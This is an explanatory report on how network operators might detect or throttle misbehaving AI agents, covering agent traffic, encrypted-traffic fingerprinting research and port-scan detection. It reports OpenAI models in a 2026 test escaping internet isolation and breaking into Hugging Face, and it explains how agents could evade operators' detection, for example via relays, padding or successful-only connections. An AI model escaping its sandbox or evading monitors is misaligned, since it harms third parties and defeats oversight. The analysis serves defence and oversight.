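# Could network operators detect or throttle misbehaving AI agents?

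## How an AI agent uses the internet, and who carries its traffic

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with tools and repeats until the task ends. People use agents to write programs, search the web, answer email and operate other software. Most agents need the internet both to reach their model and to act on other people's systems. Whoever runs an agent usually owns very little of the network in between, which belongs mostly to phone companies, cable companies, cloud hosts and other network operators, a term that here covers any company that carries or hosts traffic. Network operators already filter spam, cut off infected computers and absorb floods of junk traffic.

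A misbehaving agent is one that does unauthorised harm, whether or not a person directed it to. Its traffic passes through the same companies, so one of them might notice the agent and slow or stop it. How well that could work depends a lot on where the agent runs, where its model runs and which operator is looking.

### The loop inside an agent

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) gives the short definition that many programmers now use: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation that the surrounding program offers to the model, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a stricter test because its aim is to find unapproved agents on company laptops. Under this test, software is an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop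 that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A plain chatbot fails because it only answers. A home-made script of a few dozen lines can pass, so no list of products will ever cover all agents.

An AI model does not run tools itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the usual loop. The developer's program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details to use with it, such as a page to fetch. The program fetches the page, then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the result. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting another tool.

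An agent produces two kinds of traffic: calls to its model, and actions on websites, servers and software services. The model calls are large because each one resends the conversation so far. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) analyses measurements from 3GPP, the body that writes standards for mobile networks. In tests of a personal assistant agent, the instruction to the agent averaged 144 bytes per turn. To act on it, the agent sent about 176 kilobytes over the internet and received about 354. Resending also matters for oversight because the model provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, receives the plan and the reported result of every step.

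The customer's network does not always carry both kinds of traffic. Anthropic can run some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own machines. The website then receives a visit from Anthropic's computers, and the customer's network carries only the model call. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A web search produced mostly traffic to the model's servers, because the agent passed the search to them. Fetching a page also produced a lookup of the site's name and a download from the site.

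Many of an agent's actions create no network traffic of their own. In the coding-agent logs behind *TraceLab* (2026), the most common tool was command execution, followed by file operations such as reading and editing. The top three tools made up over 80% of calls for Claude and 95% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A command may well open a connection, for example to download a software package. Editing a local file does not, so a network operator would see only the agent's next call to the model.

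### Packets, addresses and names

Computers send data over the internet in small packets, each marked with the IP addresses of its sender and destination. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. Agents open many flows. Li and colleagues captured 276,417 in 3,114 runs, or about 89 per run.

People and programs refer to sites by domain names, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name into an address. Routing then gets the packet to that address. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), specified in *BGP-4* (Rekhter et al., 2006), to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Each network then passes the packet to a neighbour that has a route.

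Encryption hides the content of most connections from the companies that carry them, but these companies can still read the metadata, which includes addresses and the size, direction and timing of packets. Splunk's *Hunting for Threats in VPCFlows* compares such records to a phone bill, which lists who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The companies can usually read the name of the site as well, because the agent or browser sends it unencrypted at the start of the connection. Traffic fingerprinting relies on recognisable patterns in the metadata. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports such patterns in the volume and timing of agents' encrypted traffic.

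In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found that an IP address mostly fails to identify a single person or website. Fewer than 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org have an address to themselves, and a single address at the website builder Squarespace serves almost 9.8 million domains.

Users share addresses as well. Many access providers, the companies that connect homes, offices and phones to the internet, put large groups of subscribers behind one address because addresses are scarce. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, say that one address of the older and still common type, IPv4, may serve hundreds or even thousands of people. Habib and colleagues studied a day of sampled traffic at Cloudflare, which delivers websites for their owners, and found that 5% of client addresses sent 55% of the requests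 after bots were filtered out. A website that bans a misbehaving agent's address may therefore also block many other people who share it.

### The companies on the path

An access provider knows its subscribers' names because it bills them. It also logs how it assigns shared addresses, so it can usually identify which subscriber was behind one at a given moment, as Massive's *What Is CGNAT (Carrier-Grade NAT)?* explains. The website at the other end doesn't have this log.

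If the agent runs on a rented computer, the cloud host takes over this position. According to Datadog, which sells monitoring software, the default fields in a flow record from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, include the customer's account number, the source and destination addresses, the number of packets and bytes, and the start and end times. AWS can therefore link a flow to a paying account without further investigation. It also offers a monitoring service called GuardDuty that searches flow records, DNS logs and account activity for signs of attack. A cloud host can thus know a good deal about a customer's traffic, although it may not be allowed to examine all of it, or may choose not to. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that companies that rent out computing power should take on formal duties in AI regulation, including record-keeping.

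Agents often run on rented computers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* describes a scan for OpenClaw, a popular agent program that people install themselves. The scan found 17,470 copies reachable from the open internet, 98.6% of them on cloud or hosting networks. The share among all copies is probably lower, because a scan like this misses those behind home routers.

Transit carriers move traffic between networks over long distances. Their customers are mostly other networks, so a carrier can identify the company that handed it a packet but rarely the person responsible for that packet.

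A content delivery network (CDN) stands between websites and their visitors, answering requests from servers close to the visitors and shielding the sites from attack. Cloudflare, one of the largest, handles about 78 million requests per second on average and, by outside estimates, serves about a fifth of all websites. A CDN normally holds the encryption keys for the sites it serves, so the visitor's encrypted connection ends at its servers and it can read the request. From Cloudflare's logs, Habib and colleagues could count the requests from each client address, the sites visited and the labels that visiting programs gave themselves. But a CDN's customers are the websites, so in an attack it can name the victims but knows the agent's owner only by an IP address.

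The model provider does not carry most of the agent's traffic, so it is not a network operator in the ordinary sense. But it is at one end of every model call and knows which account made the call, at least when the customer buys directly. Customers often buy through another company instead. Claude Code normally contacts api.anthropic.com, but according to Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration*, its model calls go to Amazon, Google or Microsoft when the customer buys the model through one of them. Canale and Soulis also describe aggregators, which resell models from many companies through one service, and relays, which pass requests on under any domain name the owner chooses. Most agents can switch between these routes with a single setting. A network operator that watches for well-known model addresses will therefore catch ordinary agents but miss those whose users have taken mild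 precautions.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone at home rents a cloud computer, installs an agent on it and asks the agent for the price of a spare part. That person's access provider carries the instruction to the cloud host and later carries the answer back, but it carries none of the agent's traffic in between.

The agent on the rented computer opens an encrypted connection to its model provider and sends the task with a list of tools. The reply is an instruction to fetch a page from a shop's website. The agent looks up the shop's domain name, typically with a DNS server that the cloud host runs, and gets an address that belongs to a CDN. It connects to that address, gives the shop's name and sends its request. The packets may cross a transit carrier, but large cloud hosts and CDNs often connect to each other directly. The CDN decrypts the request and either answers it or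 passes it to the shop's own server. The agent includes the result in its next model call.

| Operator | Sees of the model call | Sees of the name lookup | Sees of the request to the shop | Could cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's access provider | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The owner's connection to the rented computer; the agent may keep running |
| Cloud host | Account, addresses, sizes, timing; the server name if it inspects packets | The shop's name, if the agent uses the host's DNS server | Account, addresses, sizes, timing; the shop's name if it inspects packets | One flow, all outgoing traffic, the computer or the account |
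| Transit carrier, if there is one | Addresses, sizes, timing; usually the server name if it inspects packets | Usually nothing that points to this agent | Addresses, sizes, timing; usually the shop's name if it inspects packets | Traffic to or from an address, including that of bystanders who share it |
| CDN in front of the shop | Nothing, unless the model provider is also its customer | Usually nothing, unless it also runs the shop's DNS | The full request and the address it came from, but not the account | Requests to the sites it serves |
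| Model provider | Account, full conversation and chosen action | Nothing | Only what the agent reports in its next call | The account or the model's replies, which halts the loop |

The table would look the same if the agent had been guessing passwords at the shop. The cloud host is the only company in this example that carries every step and can name the customer, but it cannot read the content. The model provider can read the agent's plan but never sees the agent carry it out. If the agent ran on a laptop at home, the access provider would see roughly what the cloud host sees in the example, but it could only disconnect the laptop, not switch it off.

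Attackers can also deliberately spread their work across several models and platforms. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that attackers using agents already do this, and that if it continues, no single observer will have enough data to detect the attacks reliably.

### Three cases

How much this matters depends on who is behind the agent and whether anyone with control over the model wants to help. Most situations fall into one of three cases.

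In the first case, a person misuses a hosted-model agent, which must contact a model provider's servers for each step of reasoning. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations in 2025, with agents doing 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic detected the attacks itself. Some malware also depends on a hosted model. LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team documented in June 2025, fetched its attack commands from a language model as it ran. If the provider refuses to answer, such an attack stalls, at least until the attacker finds another model.

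The second case is a developer's own agent that acts outside its permitted environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, models in an internal security test in July 2026 got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such a case the developer wants the agent stopped as soon as it knows, and there is no customer to ban. A network operator that spots the agent can therefore contact a developer who is willing to help. The difficulty is finding out in time and working out whose agent it is. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

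The third case is a self-hosted agent, whose model runs on hardware controlled by its operator or by the agent itself, with no cooperative provider behind it. When the model and the agent run on the same machine, calls to the model don't cross the network. Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry about a future in which sophisticated attacks come from openly available models on private hardware, where neither a model provider nor a cloud host can intervene. The agent's actions still have to reach their targets, so an access provider, a transit carrier or the target's CDN may carry them. If the operator rents the hardware, a cloud host is involved too. The hardest self-hosted agent to detect or throttle is one that already runs inside a victim's network and needs little or no command channel, the connection over which remote machines receive instructions and return results. As long as it stays there,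 companies outside that network may have no traffic to inspect.

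## What operators can learn from encrypted traffic

Network operators can read very little of the web traffic they carry. According to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which repeats figures from Cloudflare, 98.9% of web requests by people used HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, between July and September 2026. The share was 88.3% for automated requests, so any carrier along the way can still read some bots' requests in full. But an agent's calls to a hosted model nearly always use HTTPS, so operators have to rely on metadata to learn about them.

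### What a TLS 1.3 connection leaves visible

HTTPS relies on Transport Layer Security (TLS), a protocol that sets up encryption between two computers. Suppose an agent uses TLS 1.3, the current version, to contact its model provider. An on-path observer, meaning anyone whose equipment the packets pass through, can collect information at each stage:

1. **Name lookup.** An ordinary DNS query travels unencrypted, so the observer can read the provider's domain name before the connection even starts.
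2. **Addresses.** The observer can read the addresses of both ends on every packet.
3. **Opening message.** The agent sends a message called the ClientHello, which includes the name of the server it wants. One machine may host many sites, and it needs the name to know which one to answer for. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, call this name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted.
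4. **Server's reply.** TLS 1.3 encrypts most of this stage, including the certificate that proves the server's identity. Earlier versions left the certificate readable.
5. **Data.** Only the size, direction and time of each packet remain visible.

Sizes reveal a lot because TLS barely changes them. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the rule:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a small constant

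This matters more for language models than for most services. A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many providers send each token as soon as it is ready. The packet sizes then depend on the token lengths, and the gaps between packets depend on the model's speed. Earlier research by Roy Weiss and colleagues used the sizes to reconstruct parts of the answers.

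Canale and Soulis point out that an observer on the network can't tell which program on a laptop opened a connection. Their detector can, because it runs on the laptop. But when a model provider shared a CDN's addresses with unrelated sites, the detector could recognise the provider only while the laptop had the name lookup cached, which was one to five minutes. A network operator that can still read these names in traffic can log them and keep them for longer.

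### What privacy measures remove

Several technologies hide part of this metadata. Most of them move the information to another company.

| Measure | Hides from the access provider | Leaves for the access provider | Who can still read the hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted DNS | The name lookup | Addresses, server name, sizes, timing | The company that runs the DNS server |
| Encrypted Client Hello | The server name | Addresses, the hosting company's public name, sizes, timing | The CDN or host that holds the key |
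| QUIC | Transport details such as acknowledgements | Addresses, usually the server name, sizes, timing | The two ends of the connection |
| VPN | Final addresses, lookups and server names | The VPN server's address, combined sizes and timing | The VPN company |
| Tor | Final addresses, lookups and server names | The first relay's address, volume, timing | The last relay, which doesn't know who the user is |

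QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, encrypts its opening message, but anyone can compute the key from the packet itself, so an observer willing to do the extra work can still read the server name. A virtual private network (VPN) hides much more, because it sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the VPN company's server. Tor sends traffic through three relays and cuts it into pieces of equal size. Even so, *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* cites research that identified the websites people visited through VPNs and Tor from patterns in the traffic.

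Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) closes the gap in the third step above. A site publishes an encryption key through DNS. The browser uses this key to encrypt its real opening message, which it sends inside an outer one that carries a harmless name, usually that of the CDN. Rescorla and colleagues aim to make all sites behind the same provider look alike, so that an observer learns which provider the browser contacted but not which site. ECH hides the site only if DNS is encrypted too, since the browser has to look up the site's name to get the key.

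ECH became an official standard in March 2026, but very few companies offer it. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, reports a scan of 13.4 million domains that found ECH on 8.2% of them in February 2025. Cloudflare ran 99.99% of these. Roughly one in five Firefox installations made an ECH connection on a given day between April and September 2025. Many page visits still leak the site's name, because a page loads parts from several subdomains and some of them don't use ECH. In browser tests of 150,778 domains, Hajda and colleagues found 5,207 cases in which the main domain used ECH but a subdomain such as "www" or "api" repeatedly failed to.

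Agents probably lag behind browsers in adopting ECH. The major browsers switched it on in 2023, but OpenSSL, an encryption library that many other programs use, still didn't support it in early 2026. An agent that controls Chrome might therefore hide the name of a site it visits while its own script reveals the name of its model provider. Hiding the name may not help much anyway. *Exposing LLM User Privacy* reports that chatgpt.com kept to a limited set of IP addresses for hours at a time, so an observer could detect a session from the addresses alone.

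An operator could try to see site names again by blocking ECH. *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention* (2025) reports that Russia blocks Cloudflare's version. The filter looks for the outer name that Cloudflare's sites share, and a single ECH configuration there can cover more than a million domains, so blocking that name disrupts many unrelated sites. Blocking every connection that contains ECH would be worse, because browsers add a dummy version to ordinary connections so that anyone who blocks the feature also breaks normal traffic.

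### How traffic fingerprinting works

When names are hidden, an operator can still see the sizes and timing of traffic. Traffic fingerprinting compares these with recordings of known activity to try to infer what produced the traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of the method that covers most of the research on language models.

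The observer starts with a trace, which is a list of packets with a time, a size and a direction for each. An invented trace of an agent might begin like this:

| Time (seconds) | Size (bytes) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1,400 | Out |
| 0.52 | 210 | In |
| 0.55 | 204 | In |
| 0.59 | 213 | In |
| 2.40 | 1,380 | Out |

The next step is to turn the list into numbers that a computer can compare. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in the same direction. The three incoming packets form one burst of 627 bytes that lasts 0.07 seconds. After a pause of 1.81 seconds, perhaps because it is running a tool, the agent sends its next request. Pouryousef and colleagues calculate 176 statistics for each trace, covering bursts, pauses, packet sizes, rates and order, then drop the eight that never vary, leaving 168.

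The observer also needs labelled examples, which it can make by using the services itself and recording which model or task produced each trace. A classifier then learns which statistics go with which label. Pouryousef and colleagues mostly use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They test it on prompts that were not in the training data, to check that it has not just learned to recognise particular questions.

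Plain accuracy is a poor measure when some labels are much more common than others. If 90 of 100 traces come from chatbots and 10 from agents, a classifier that answers "chatbot" every time is right 90% of the time and useless. Balanced accuracy (BA) avoids this by working out recall, the share of cases that the classifier catches, for each label separately and then taking the average:

BA = (1/C) × Σ TPᵢ / (TPᵢ + FNᵢ)

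C is the number of labels. For label i, TPᵢ is the number of traces that the classifier correctly gave that label, and FNᵢ is the number that should have had that label but were given another. The lazy classifier has a recall of 100% for chatbots and 0% for agents, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Another common measure, F1, combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

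### Topics of conversation

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could identify encrypted conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added extra spaces to make every request unique, in case a provider stored and reused its answers. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the encrypted replies, keeping a fifth of the money-laundering questions for the test.

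McDonald and Bar Or score the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and reaches 100% for a perfect classifier. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually mattered more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave 64%.

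Conversations about money laundering would make up a far smaller share of real traffic than they did in this test. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to traffic with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20% of the target conversations (recall) without wrongly flagging any others (100% precision).

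This projection is less reliable than the score above. For four of the models, precision drops straight from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. A single false alarm would cause exactly that drop in a test with about 2,300 ordinary questions, a fifth of the total. If so, "100% precision" means no false alarms in about 2,300 tries, and the true rate could still be several in 10,000, which would easily outnumber the one real case. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the figures are extrapolations. An access provider might do better than they did, though, because they used only single questions and it could watch the same subscriber for months. Their classifiers also kept improving with more training data.

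### Which agent someone is using

*Exposing LLM User Privacy* extends the method from chatbots to agents with a system called AgentPrint. It targeted 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can publish. An automated browser gave the GPTs tasks designed to trigger their special functions, and the researchers recorded 7,311 traffic traces. AgentPrint divides each trace into 1,800 time windows and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each window. It then uses a neural network to find patterns in these counts.

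Different activities produce recognisable patterns in encrypted traffic. A web search produces one burst during the search and another during the summary. Generating an image produces some text, then a wait, then a large transfer. AgentPrint identified which of the 50 GPTs was in use with an F1 of 0.866. It misidentified text-only GPTs more often than those with unusual tools.

The F1 score of 0.866 assumes that the person is using one of the 50 GPTs and that the observer can record every connection the browser opens. With only the main connection to ChatGPT, F1 falls to 0.824. When some unfamiliar GPTs are mixed in, it is 0.848 for all connections and 0.812 for the main one. These drops are small, but the test included only 428 traces from 166 unfamiliar GPTs, while about 755,000 GPTs existed in October 2024.

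AgentPrint's recordings would also be of little use for catching an attack, because they contain only the traffic of the person's browser, while the GPTs' built-in tools run on OpenAI's servers. An access provider could use the recordings to guess which assistant a subscriber has opened, but would learn little about what the assistant was doing to anyone else's systems.

### Which model and which task

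Pouryousef and colleagues wanted to give researchers a common set of recordings for comparing such attacks. They ran 60 prompts 100 times on each of 10 models, producing 60,000 recordings. The prompts fall into six categories, including summarising, writing code and mathematical reasoning. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including fixing bugs, analysing contracts and bargaining. In some teams the agents communicated directly, and in others a central planner coordinated them.

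The abstract reports better results than the detailed results do, and Pouryousef and colleagues don't explain the difference.

| What the classifier had to identify | Chance level | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 models | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| One of 6 prompt categories | 16.7% | 76.7% | 65.1% with all traffic, 67.4% with replies only |
| One of 10 team tasks | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% without a central planner, 86.0% with one |

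The number of team runs is also unclear. The abstract gives 2,838, but the methods section gives 4,070 successful runs, of which 3,970 had valid recordings and were kept. The paper doesn't specify which set produced the results, so the lower figures in the right-hand column, which are still far above chance, are safer to use.

Burst statistics alone identified models with 94.2% accuracy, while total volume and direction reached only 30.2%. The flow records that cloud hosts commonly keep contain totals, not individual packets. To get anything like the published accuracy, an operator would need to record or summarise traffic packet by packet, which takes many more resources on a busy network.

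The signal may also come from the serving software rather than the model. For each model, the smallest burst in a reply was almost the same size every time, and there were eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the serving software might add a fixed record to each reply. If so, a routine software update could change the fingerprint even if the model stayed the same.

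Several features of the experiment make the task easier than it would be for an operator:

- **The list of answers is closed.** Every trace belongs to one of the labels that the classifier knows. It never has to answer "none of these", which would be the right answer for nearly all internet traffic.
- **The recording point is next to the client.** For the agent teams, it was an interface inside the computer itself. The packets didn't pass through congested links, shared addresses or VPNs first.
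- **The models are small and run locally.** They have roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and all the agent teams used the same 3-billion-parameter model. Large commercial services batch and pad their replies in ways that this set-up does not reproduce.
- **The traces are already separated.** Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer knows where each conversation or team run begins and ends. An operator would first have to cut it out of everything else that a customer does at the same time.

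The classifier in the experiment doesn't get IP addresses, so its task is in one respect harder than a real operator's. An operator can see the addresses and can often tell from them that someone is contacting a particular provider, without any fingerprinting.

The results also weaken under some changes in conditions. Accuracy is still 92.2% when the number of possible models doubles from 10 to 20, but adding instructions around the prompts reduces it from 93.2% to 69.5%. For agent teams, a classifier trained on one form of coordination and tested on the other was only 52% accurate, compared with 83% when the form stayed the same. This suggests that recognising agents in general will be difficult, because people often rearrange them. Seeing only part of a team is less of a problem. With traffic from a single agent, accuracy was 66.5% for teams without a planner and 78% for teams with one.

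None of these experiments tried to distinguish harmful from harmless activity. An operator that knows a subscriber's agents are fixing bugs still doesn't know whose software it is or whether the owner agreed. The ANT dataset, covered in the next section, comes closer to addressing that problem.

### Padding and the conflict over privacy

Model providers can weaken these attacks by changing what they send. McDonald and Bar Or tested three such changes, using GPT-4o mini as a difficult case.

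| Defence | How it works | Attack score before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | Extra data in every message |
| Batching | Sends five tokens together | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets | Adds dummy messages at random times | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching protected most other models much better than this one. Even the small drops in the table may matter a lot when the target is rare. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service scored 93.4% with no added padding. At that score and the ratio of 10,000 to one, a classifier set to catch half of the target conversations would have been right in about one alarm out of 250. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that padding probably removes the practical risk for now, although better attacks could bring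 it back. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would protect users more thoroughly, but it would waste a lot of bandwidth and slow down the answers.

Cloudflare added random padding to its AI products in 2024, after the work by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or began warning 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or never replied. All the results in *Whisper Leak* date from before these fixes, so an operator trying the same attack on the patched services today would probably do worse.

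Padding probably hides an agent's routine less well than it hides a topic, because an agent has to wait for its tools and padding individual messages doesn't remove the wait. Pouryousef and colleagues removed every statistic about packet sizes and data volumes, leaving only those about timing, pauses and the order of events. The classifier still recognised the team's task 54.0% of the time without a planner and 58.7% with one.

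The same sizes and pauses in traffic that reveal a coding agent can also reveal that a person is asking about an illness or a legal problem. An access provider that searched for agents this way would be doing what McDonald and Bar Or describe as an attack, and they list access providers and governments among the likely attackers. The provider also couldn't limit the search to customers with agents, because it would have to analyse every customer's traffic to identify them.

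Traffic observed over time can reveal more about a person. *Exposing LLM User Privacy* used the list of GPTs that a person favours to guess which of 12 broad occupational groups they belonged to. The right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated people in jobs where language models are useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real people. The researchers asked the real people which GPTs they would use, rather than recording their traffic, and then added errors at AgentPrint's error rate.

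Model providers have a reason to pad their replies, because padding protects their customers, but it also takes evidence away from network operators. Providers lose no evidence themselves, since they can read the conversations. Operators would also need legal permission to analyse customers' traffic this way, and whether they have it depends on the country.

Fingerprinting encrypted traffic seems to offer too little benefit to justify the intrusion in most cases. The provider of a hosted model has far better evidence than packet sizes, and an agent that runs its model on its own machine sends no model calls over the network for an operator to analyse. Fingerprinting is most useful when an agent calls a model on another machine and whoever runs that model won't cooperate. Even then, the operator needs labelled recordings of a similar set-up, and the agent's owner can also add padding.

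### Agents on their own encrypted network

Agents can also communicate with each other over encrypted channels, without a model provider in between. Pilot Protocol, an overlay network that runs on top of the ordinary internet, gives each agent a virtual address and encrypts messages end to end. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) studied 626 agents on the network, most of them copies of OpenClaw. Calin's company, Vulture Labs, develops and runs Pilot Protocol.

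Before two agents can exchange messages, they must agree to trust each other. A central registry passes on the trust request and stores the result. The agents then send encrypted messages inside ordinary internet packets, and not even Vulture Labs can read them. According to Calin, each packet's source, destination, port, size and timing remain visible.

Calin nevertheless mapped the network in detail. On 11 February 2026, it had 1,567 trust links between different agents, and 412 of the 626 agents belonged to a single connected group. The best-connected agent had 39 links. More than half of the agents described their abilities with labels such as "analytics" or "writing".

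All of this came from the registry, and an access provider would see much less. It could record packets between real internet addresses, and the contact each agent makes with the registry every 30 seconds. That would probably be enough to recognise that a subscriber is running Pilot Protocol. The provider couldn't see the labels or the whole map of trust links. When two agents can't connect directly, a relay passes their packets on, and an access provider near one of them would see only the relay's address, not the other agent's.

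Even the map reveals little about behaviour, because a trust link shows only that two agents are allowed to communicate. Calin takes the registry's 149,170 requests, about 238 per agent, as a sign of active participation. But an idle agent that contacted the registry every 30 seconds would make that many in two hours. Calin also writes that most of the agents found and joined the network without human direction. The registry's data can't confirm this, because agents that people installed by hand look the same in it. 64% of the agents had a trust link to themselves, which Calin suggests may come from automated set-up scripts.

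The registry is still a much better place than a carrier to look for a misbehaving agent on such a network, because Vulture Labs can list every member and every link. People who want to avoid being listed could run a private registry or design a network that doesn't need one. Carriers would then see only encrypted packets travelling between addresses.

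## Telling harmful agents from ordinary ones

An operator can recognise an agent without knowing whether it is doing harm. An agent that tests a company's website for weaknesses sends the same packets whether or not the company hired the agent's owner to test it.

Canale and Soulis make a similar point about recognising agents. They call two programs behavioural twins when both behave identically but contact different services, such as an agent that calls a language model and an ordinary script that calls a directory of software packages. A detector that looks only at behaviour has to treat the twins alike, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. A hired security tester and an intruder pose the same problem, because the contract that authorises the tester doesn't appear in network traffic.

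Still, some harmful behaviour is unusual enough that an operator can pick it out without reading any content.

### Behaviour visible in flows

The table lists four patterns that operators commonly look for. A port is a numbered entry point on a computer, one for each service it offers.

| Behaviour | Pattern in the flows | Harmless activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | One source tries many addresses or ports, and most attempts fail | Search engine crawlers, security surveys |
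| Flood | Many sources send heavy traffic to one target | Ticket sales, product launches |
| Regular check-ins | One machine contacts the same server at steady intervals | Software update checks, Pilot Protocol agents contacting their registry |
| Bulk upload | Much more data leaves a machine than usual | Backups, agents resending long conversations to a model |

These patterns can be useful. For example, a sweep of ports set off an alert at OpenAI in 2026. But an operator may not be in the right place to see them. In January 2026, members of the NANOG mailing list for network operators discussed floods from a botnet, a large group of infected devices under one attacker's control. Mel Beckman argued that an access provider can't recognise its own customers' part in such a flood, because each home sends what looks like normal web traffic. The load becomes abnormal only where thousands of these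 streams meet. Ramasubramanian (2026), in *Re: ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, replied that access providers would have to rely on outside lists of infected machines. A large team of agents that each sent a moderate number of requests to the same victim would pose the same difficulty.

### The threshold random walk

Scans are easier to recognize, because the traffic from a single source is enough to reveal one. A scanner guesses addresses, and most guesses are wrong. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) studied traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where only about 4.4% of the addresses were in use. Ordinary visitors usually know the address they want, so most of their connections succeed.

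Jung and colleagues turned this difference into a detector, the threshold random walk. For every outside address, the detector keeps a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations fit the connections so far:

Λ = Π P(Yᵢ | scanner) / P(Yᵢ | benign)

Yᵢ is the outcome, success or failure, of the first connection to the i-th distinct address inside the network. Π means the detector multiplies the ratios for all outcomes. Jung and colleagues assumed that benign visitors succeed 80% of the time and scanners 20%. Each failure therefore multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

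The detector stops when Λ crosses one of two thresholds. To catch at least 99% of scanners while wrongly flagging at most 1% of benign visitors, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower one is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. Three straight failures bring Λ to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, so the detector declares a scanner. Mixed results take longer, so a scanner makes 5.4 attempts on average before the detector decides, or 11.8 if 40% of its attempts succeed. Scanning slowly doesn't help the scanner, because the detector ignores the time between attempts.

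In one day of traffic at the Berkeley laboratory, the detector caught all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing system had found. It needed about four connection attempts to catch each one, while the existing system waited for 20. It also wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 benign hosts, 29 of which were web crawlers and proxies (machines that pass on other people's requests). These figures somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because Jung and colleagues had no independent list of all the scanners and sorted many hosts into "benign" and "suspect" by their share of failed connections. They describe this argument as nearly circular, since that share is very close to what the detector measures.

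An agent that finds working addresses in DNS or a search engine before it connects would not trigger this detector, because nearly all its connections would succeed. After four successes, Λ is 1/256, and the detector classifies the agent as benign and stops checking it. The agent could then attack thirty chosen companies one after another. An agent guessing passwords at a single shop would also escape detection, because repeated connections to one address count only once. Jung and colleagues also left out scans that an attacker spreads over many source addresses.

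Later work tried to close part of this gap. The dissertation *Real-time detection of malicious network activity using stochastic models* applies the same mathematics to worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that already have a list of targets. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) describes the resulting test, which flags machines that contact new destinations abnormally fast. The test suits worms because they need to spread quickly. But it could miss a harmful agent that spends a day on each of thirty targets, and could flag an ordinary research agent that opens many new connections within minutes.

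Transit carriers also have to work with incomplete data, because their links are so busy that their routers often record only a sample of the packets. In *Impact of Packet Sampling on Portscan Detection*, Mai, Sridharan and colleagues (2006) ran a version of the threshold random walk on traffic from the backbone of Sprint, a large American carrier. This version treated a connection as failed if it consisted only of an opening packet. When they kept one packet in ten, only the opening packet remained from many successful connections, so the test counted them as failures. On one link with 65 known scanners, false alarms rose from 20 to 167.

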